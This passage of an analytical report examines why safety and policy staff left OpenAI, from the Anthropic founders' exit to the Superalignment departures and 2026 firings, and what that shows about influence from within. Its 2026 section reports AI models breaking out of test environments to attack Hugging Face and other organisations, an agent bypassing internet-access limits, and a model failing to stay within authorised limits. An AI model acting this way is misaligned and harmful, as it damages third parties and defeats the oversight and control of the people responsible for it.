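Waiting may also have made the launch worse. Google could have tested a limited chatbot in 2021 under its own standards, with no competitor to catch. By the time it launched one, it was in a hurry and had talked about accepting lower fairness scores. This resembles Christiano's argument that holding a technology back can lead to a more sudden rush later.

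The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Microsoft, which had to put new limits on its Bing chatbot within weeks of launch because of inaccurate answers and other problems. The Journal wrote that Google's approach "could prove to be prudent", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Google did avoid being first with a faulty chatbot, and it could learn from its competitors' mistakes before it opened Bard, though it had only about a month to learn from Bing's.

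## Why did safety and policy staff leave OpenAI in 2020 and 2021?

Over about three months around the turn of 2021, OpenAI lost the people who led its alignment, interpretability and policy work, as well as Dario Amodei, who set its research direction with Ilya Sutskever. Most of them founded or joined Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic's founders say they left over safety and trust, while others who were there also describe fights over power and credit. Most of the evidence about why they left came out after the two companies had started competing.

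### Who left

Many of the dates below come from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time. Its contributors relied partly on tweets and LinkedIn profiles, so some dates may be off by a few weeks.

| Left | Name | Work at OpenAI | Safety and policy, or models? | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; earlier led the safety team | Both | Anthropic |
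| December 2020 | Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Safety and policy | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Jack Clark | Policy director | Policy | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Chris Olah | Led interpretability | Safety | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Models | Anthropic |
| December 2020 | Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling laws | Mostly models | Anthropic |
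| December 2020 | Jared Kaplan | Consultant on scaling laws; physics professor | Models | Anthropic |
| Around the new year | Tom Henighan | Technical staff on the safety team | Safety | Anthropic |
| Around the new year | Benjamin Mann | Engineer on GPT-3 | Models | Anthropic |
| January 2021 | Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Early 2021 | Paul Christiano | Led the language-model alignment team | Safety | Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
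| February 2021 | Amanda Askell | Policy researcher | Policy | Anthropic |
| By August 2022 | Danny Hernandez | Forecast AI progress | Policy | Anthropic |

The first seven people in the table are usually listed as Anthropic's founders. OpenAI said "a handful" of colleagues left with Amodei, while Keach Hagey, in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, counted the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen" others. The totals probably differ because people kept leaving for several weeks. Not everyone who left was worried about safety. Jacob Jackson, for example, left at about the same time to work on same.energy, an image search site.

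Nobody seems to have published a list of OpenAI's safety and policy staff at the end of 2020, so the share who left can't be established. The closest figure covers only the main alignment team, then called Reflection. In August 2022, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that four of its seven members were still at the company and none had gone to Anthropic. So three of the seven, including Christiano, had left in about 20 months. The figure leaves out the interpretability and policy teams, whose leaders left for Anthropic.

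### What they said at the time

OpenAI announced Amodei's departure on December 29, 2020, in very friendly terms. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new project. Earlier that month, Amodei had told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. The only hint of a reason was that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

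OpenAI, by contrast, was bringing research and products closer together. In the same announcement, it put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships, citing her leadership of the API's launch. Altman called safety a key part of her new job. The change would not have reassured anyone who thought products already had too much influence over research.

The mood in private was much worse. In September 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose published an account of the split in The Atlantic, based on more than 150 interviews and on internal emails and chats. According to a Chinese summary, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), seven people announced their resignations at a company video meeting. Clark had just typed a message telling everyone he loved them when OpenAI removed all seven from the call, cut off their email and locked their laptops.

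The seven had also prepared, using a secret group chat to discuss whom to recruit, how to raise money and how many chips they would need. They called the negotiations with OpenAI "The Divorce". The two sides discussed how many employees could go, how long each company should avoid hiring the other's staff, and whether they could criticize each other in public. Negotiating over public criticism gave both sides good reason to be polite, so the announcement is weak evidence that they parted on good terms.

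Some outsiders immediately suspected a disagreement over safety. One contributor to *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wrote that losing Olah and Clark as well made OpenAI's effect on AI risk look worse. But these outsiders inferred a disagreement from who had left, because none of those leaving had publicly given it as a reason.

### Safety and commerce

In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao writes that Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's other executives fundamentally disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilization. OpenAI's decisions to accept a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019 and to sell access to GPT-3 in 2020 turned this disagreement into a practical dispute.

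The Microsoft dispute was about OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Another summary of Roose's article, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, reports that Amodei wanted to make sure Microsoft couldn't veto a future acquisition of OpenAI. A veto could have made the promise worthless, because an acquisition was the most likely way to carry it out.

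Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused. Amodei suspected that Altman had never asked, according to *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. His suspicion shows how a disagreement about a safety clause became one about honesty, but it doesn't prove that Altman misled him.

The same thing happened with GPT-3, whose release the safety team had wanted to control more tightly. During the private test, Amodei asked Altman for a list of approved customers. 龙 recounts that Altman sent one, and that Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned. But the policy staff did sometimes get their way. Altman had promised early access to the rapper Kanye West, and Clark vetoed this, partly because West was behaving more and more erratically.

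The best evidence that commerce mattered is a long memo, described by Hagey, that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which study safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the market group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He wrote this before he had a company to promote, although he was already planning one.

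Amodei had himself pushed to train GPT-3 as fast as possible, which made him an awkward critic of OpenAI's direction. Some people who shared his worries stayed. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton wrote that GPT-3 and the API had increased competition between companies over language models, and that OpenAI could have foreseen this, though not easily. He also thought OpenAI should put more of its effort into alignment. He held these views while working there, so agreement with the safety argument can't fully explain why people left.

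### Trust

Amodei made a similar point in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said there had been valid disagreements over safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". He said it was hard to stay because he felt that he couldn't trust people, that they weren't honest, and that their values were not what they claimed.

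This account deserves some caution, because Anthropic benefits when its chief executive calls a competitor dishonest. But the company presents itself as safer than OpenAI, so he had little to gain from saying that safety disagreements alone would not have made him leave. Evidence from well before the split also suggests that he distrusted OpenAI's leaders.

In 2017 OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk, its main funder, was pulling back. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help coordinate AI companies and governments. In Hagey's account, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, thought OpenAI could build on this idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

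In Roose's version, as 龙 summarizes it, the idea was partly Sutskever's, and governments would have bid at auction for rights to OpenAI's future technology. Brockman and Sutskever reportedly reasoned that governments would eventually take control of AGI anyway, so OpenAI might as well be paid for it. In an email that December, Amodei warned that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei wrote the email three years before he left. It shows what he believed was being proposed, but not how close OpenAI came to doing it.

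Amodei then began to trust Altman less. Musk had asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 staff, one of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei found this cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if they were not in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. Amodei later learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

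Hagey also describes a shouting match a few months after November 2019. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in that executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said it.

None of these episodes was about a dangerous model, but people worried about AI could still see an untrustworthy chief executive as a safety problem. According to Hao, Amodei thought it was more than ordinary executive behaviour when Altman told people what they wanted to hear, because Altman might one day control a technology that could decide humanity's fate.

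### Power and credit

Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, and many of the quarrels they describe were ordinary office politics. The worst was over the GPT project. Brockman wanted to work on it, and Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Amodei mortified Radford by giving Radford's reluctance to work with Brockman as one of his reasons, and Brockman stayed off the project.

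Amodei also felt that he didn't get enough credit. In 2018 he was angry that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama, which he learned only because Brockman asked him to check a slide. When Altman made him vice president of research in 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on."

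By March 2020 the executives were again getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucracy to get her own way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". She replied point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw his review.

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was explicitly about safety, but reporting to the board would also have given Amodei more power to insist on it, so his demands fit either explanation.

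### A lab of their own

In an interview at Stanford in June 2026, Daniela said the founders left both because they disagreed with the company and because they saw an opportunity to build one with safety and responsibility at its centre, according to Globes' *שני אחים, עיתונאי ויזם*. Her brother told Bloomberg that there was little point in arguing with people whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust, and that it was better for each side to go its own way.

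Friendship helps explain why so many left together. Globes reports that Daniela had known Kaplan and Olah for years, that Brown and McCandlish had shared a flat, and that the Amodeis had managed the other founders' work at OpenAI. The detailed accounts of the quarrels are nearly all about Dario and Daniela. Others may have left because they agreed with the Amodeis or wanted to keep working with them.

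Anthropic began in 2021 as a research lab that put safety first, but didn't remain mainly a research project. By June 2026, Amodei was saying it had the most revenue of any AI company. He told Bloomberg that a lab needs a business because training models is so expensive, and that Anthropic sells mainly to other businesses because consumer products reward companies for holding people's attention. This is very different from the memo's 25% market, though it doesn't show that he was insincere when he wrote the memo.

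Distrust of OpenAI's leaders seems the best single explanation for the Amodeis' departure. It connects the dispute over Microsoft with the quarrels about power, and would explain why people with similar safety worries could stay if they trusted Altman more. The disagreement about safety was also real, and probably made the distrust feel much more urgent.

### Christiano's departure

Christiano left within weeks of the others but founded ARC instead of joining Anthropic. He said he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems in alignment, which fits ARC's first report, on latent knowledge.

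He was still very worried about AI. In his interview with Filan, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse on average, counting the cases where alignment succeeds. But public accounts of the fights at OpenAI don't describe him as taking part, and the timing of his departure alone isn't enough to count it as a protest against Altman.

### Who was left?

In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one person wondered what alignment research OpenAI still had after Christiano left. Another replied that Leike had just joined to lead the alignment team. Leike arrived in January 2021, so OpenAI replaced Christiano almost immediately.

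The alignment team then grew quickly from the seven people it had at the time of the split. By August 2022, according to Hilton, OpenAI had roughly 30 people in alignment research, 15 in policy research and 100 in capabilities research, so alignment made up about a fifth of its research staff. These figures slightly overstate the growth, because the 30 included people who worked on making current products better aligned, and the seven left out Olah's group. Several of Olah's former colleagues had stayed, but most no longer worked on interpretability, and most of OpenAI's interpretability research had stopped.

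New recruits had become easier to find. Hao writes that AI safety funding from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged people worried about AI to work at the big labs, so people from the same group joined Anthropic and replaced staff who had left OpenAI. OpenAI's hires included Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the long-term risks of AI.

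Hilton used the figure of four out of seven to argue that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had not left for Anthropic. Commenters accepted the number but thought it gave the wrong impression, because many people who cared about safety had worked in engineering or other roles. One reply named 13 people who had gone to Anthropic, including Kaplan, who had only been a consultant. The commenter warned that the list was incomplete and hadn't tried to count everyone OpenAI had hired since. Hilton then added a note that his figure was not meant to give a complete picture of the split.

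Both sides were partly right. Most of the alignment team stayed, but OpenAI lost nearly all the senior people who had advocated for safety, as well as some of the main builders of GPT-3. It also lost a sympathetic director when Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, left the board. Helen Toner, who was also concerned about AI risk, later joined it.

Hilton showed a draft of his post to Altman and Murati before publishing it. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he had changed many of his opinions. He also told readers to be wary of OpenAI's leaders, who he said had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

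## What do the departures show about influence from within?

The people who left OpenAI around the turn of 2021 to found Anthropic included two vice presidents and the policy director. It is natural to ask who could have changed the company if they couldn't. The argument runs like this:

1. Dario Amodei and his colleagues had seniority, access to the models and a say in OpenAI's research.
2. They left because they could not change the company's direction.
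3. Safety staff with less standing had even less chance of changing it.
4. So working inside OpenAI was not an effective way to change its direction.

### Had they failed to change OpenAI?

Nobody disputes that the people who left had standing, but it is less clear that they left because they had failed to influence their labs. Amodei blamed distrust more than disagreements over safety, some of the others may have followed friends, and Christiano wanted to do theoretical research. Someone could have had plenty of influence and still left for any of these reasons.

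They had also changed a good deal at OpenAI. Amodei, Clark and Brundage helped plan the staged release of GPT-2, and Clark stopped Altman from giving Kanye West early access to GPT-3. Karen Hao reports that Amodei also got his way on training GPT-3 as fast as possible, but not on holding it back afterwards. This suggests that OpenAI's most senior safety advocate could speed the company up but couldn't make it wait once it had something to sell, which is a narrower conclusion than the original argument.

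Junior staff didn't always have less influence. A year after the split, OpenAI made InstructGPT, which its alignment team had helped build, the default for its customers. Researchers whose methods improve the product don't need to win an argument with the chief executive to get them adopted. Altman may also have found it easier to give way to junior staff because they weren't competing with him for control of the company, as Amodei was to some extent. But seniority should help when a proposal would cost the company money, so others would probably have done no better than Amodei with such proposals.

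### Other ways to read the departures

Amodei may have had a lot of influence and left because he wanted control. He kept Greg Brockman off the GPT project and would stay only if he reported directly to the board. Few employees could make such demands. However, reporting to the board is well short of running the company, and anyone who thought the chief executive was dishonest would want a way around him. There is also much less evidence about what the other leavers wanted. If Amodei did have influence and left to get control, the departures show little about staff who would have settled for less.

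Leaving may also have been a way to influence OpenAI from outside. On September 12, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report published by KJZZ. A competitor can apply pressure that an employee can't, because customers and recruits can compare the two companies. But OpenAI's AI agents had hacked into several companies that summer, so Altman had other reasons to agree. Anthropic's founders had worried about a race, yet their company also gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. Anthropic has had internal critics too, one of whom resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about where the technology was heading.

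The departures may also have removed the people best placed to object later. The Amodeis and Clark had left by the time executives ordered the quick launch of ChatGPT in 2022, though they probably wouldn't have stopped it, since Amodei had already lost a similar argument over GPT-3. Their absence may have mattered more a year later, when the directors dismissed Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded employees appear not to have signed. If a few respected executives had sided with the directors, the staff might have been less united, though this is speculation.

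### When does a threat to leave work?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Voice is more informative because people explain what is wrong, whereas a departure is only a warning sign.

Hirschman used the example of a state school that is getting worse. The parents who care most about quality, and who could have explained what had gone wrong, move their children to private schools. The school has no financial reason to win them back. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2021. It lost many of its best-informed critics, replaced Christiano with Leike almost immediately, and kept selling access to GPT-3.

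Exit can even suit the people in charge. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. But he later described how exit strengthened voice in East Germany in 1989, when so many people left that those who wanted to stay demonstrated for change.

Threatening to leave is a form of voice that depends on exit. As a rough rule, a company has a reason to give way if

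p × L > C

where p is the probability that the people will really go, L is what the company would lose, and C is the cost of doing what they ask. Suppose losing one researcher would cost $20 million and delaying a launch would cost $50 million. The company will refuse even if it is certain that the researcher means it. If ten such people threaten to go together, the possible loss is $200 million, and a 30% chance that they mean it is enough, because 0.3 × 200 is 60. The figures are invented, and a real company would also worry about encouraging more threats.

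In November 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to leave all at once unless Altman returned. The directors could grant this demand within days, and they did. This was the most effective known threat to leave OpenAI, and it was made in support of Altman, whom some of the safety staff didn't trust.

The group that left for Anthropic was in a stronger position than most safety staff because it included some of the main builders of GPT-3. Altman asked Amodei to stay, but no account describes Amodei offering to stay in return for a slower release. Amodei was already planning a new company, and an employer has no reason to make concessions to someone it thinks will leave anyway.

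### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 the Superalignment team seemed to have what its predecessors had lacked. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led it, was a founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a board member. OpenAI had also publicly promised the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team needed compute, meaning the use of computer chips, to run its experiments.

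In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that amount. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team still published its study of weak teachers, but one source said the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

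OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was vague from the start. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The 20% was also a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. If the team got 5% of that original amount each year while OpenAI's total doubled annually, the total would be eight times as large by the fourth year and the team's share would be about 0.6%.

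Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's dismissal and return. Sutskever had voted to dismiss him and never came back to work, which left the team with nobody influential enough to win arguments about chips. One source disagreed and said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with Altman, but if the other source is right, even Sutskever couldn't get what OpenAI had promised.

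Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted only "I resigned" on May 15, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, and explained why two days later. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

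Leike told the remaining employees that he believed they could change the culture and that he was counting on them. Sutskever was more positive, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve as the models did. They wanted to rely more on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. This disagreement about research could explain some of the refusals even if no one was indifferent to safety. However, William Saunders, who had worked on the team, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024).

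In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI how it would keep the promise and, if it wouldn't, what share of its computing resources it was giving to safety. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to give 20% of those resources to safety research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI also claimed that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

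The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described making ChatGPT safer as separate work. If OpenAI counts all safety research, it could keep its promise without giving Superalignment anything extra. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would let anyone check. Under either interpretation, the team did not get the resources it thought it had been given, despite a public promise and a founder's backing.

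### The departures of 2024

By Transformer's count, eight people known for their concerns about safety had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. Six were Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, and Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project. The other two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, were researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI accused them of leaking information, but it wasn't clear what information. Exit in Hirschman's sense is voluntary, so these two shouldn't count as people who gave up on changing the company.

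More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Those who left included John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, who had all written important safety papers. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. He described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

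These figures are one former employee's estimate, and they leave out people who worked on the safety of current products. It is hard to say how unusual the losses were without knowing how many people normally leave OpenAI in a year. Kokotajlo also couldn't speak for everyone's motives. OpenAI said it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

Some well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the concern about AGI was overhyped, and they might regard a shift towards current products as sensible. Their objection is about whether the safety staff should have had more influence, which is a separate question from how much they had.

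Kokotajlo wished he had left earlier, but he didn't regret joining. Although his view was bleak, he thought he had "probably made a positive difference" by working inside. He also said some of the safety researchers who stayed had found other teams where they could do similar work.

Leaving also let people speak more openly. Saunders testified to the Senate, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times about the Bing test in India. They also wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill, saying that OpenAI's complaints about it did "not seem in good faith". Speaking out after leaving may have more effect on governments than complaining inside the company.

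Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements banned criticism of the company, and departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo gave up his shares so that he could speak. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Senator Chuck Grassley worried that such agreements might stop employees from reporting problems to regulators. OpenAI later promised not to enforce the ban except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Employees who left quietly before May 2024 may have had no complaints, or may have stayed silent to keep their shares.

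### Dismissals and pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's executives ignored a warning and then, a few months later, stopped a release. Two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models would come out on time, and the employees said OpenAI added no new protections. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard published a shortened version of its report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

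OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

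These decisions presumably cost OpenAI money, so they are better evidence of caution than a statement of principle would be. They also fit Leike's hope that good measurements would have more influence than a few people's unease, since the people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had results, while the two employees had a worry about monitoring. But OpenAI had also just suffered a public disaster, which may have mattered more than the worry or the results. It isn't clear from the reports who inside the company argued for the pauses, so the safety staff may deserve much of the credit or very little.

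Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such reorganisation in less than two years. The change could bring safety staff closer to decisions about research, or make it harder for them to disagree with the person running research.

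Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined "pacing" to mean slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for such a slowdown.

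OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, disagree about the reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was for how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT staff to remove it. The staff did not remove it, according to the letter, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

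In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it still intended to bring in outside assessors. It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

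Even if OpenAI had good reasons, other employees may become more careful about talking to outside experts if they don't know where the limits are. In the letter, the three asked for clear rules on this. But the letter also gives some evidence that staff had been able to speak up. They wrote that until the firings they could disagree openly, and that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with directors and top executives.

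None of this shows what would have happened at OpenAI in 2020, because by 2026 the company had much more powerful models, more money at stake and mostly different people in charge of safety. The later cases are more useful for testing general claims. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra makes it hard to argue that an AI company will never hold back an important model for safety reasons. Superalignment, which OpenAI created within the period this report covers, shows that a senior sponsor and a public promise are not always enough.

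Staying doesn't prove influence either. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win more independence from Google and failed, but Hassabis and Legg stayed, so departures alone would not reveal that failure.

### What outsiders don't see

Resignations are more likely to make the news than warnings that managers quietly act on. Suppose safety staff raise 100 concerns in a year, managers deal with 80 of them, and two of the other 20 lead to resignations. Outsiders would see two resignations, and they might see the same number if managers had ignored all 100 concerns.

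This doesn't make resignations worthless as evidence. Suppose you begin by thinking it equally likely that safety staff have a lot of influence or very little. You might guess that a group departure like the one in 2020 and 2021 has a 60% chance of happening if they have little influence, and a 30% chance if they have a lot, since successful people also leave to start companies. After seeing the departure, the probability that they had little influence rises from 50% to

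0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%

The inputs are guesses, but they show why a departure with several plausible causes is only moderate evidence. The Superalignment departures are stronger evidence because several people described specific requests that executives had refused.

The hidden cases also include failures. Companies have good reasons to publicise the times they listened, as OpenAI did when it described the testing of GPT-4. People who lose an argument and stay rarely say so in public. The two employees who complained about monitoring in 2026 lost theirs, and the public learned of their emails only after OpenAI's models had attacked other companies, and probably never would have otherwise.
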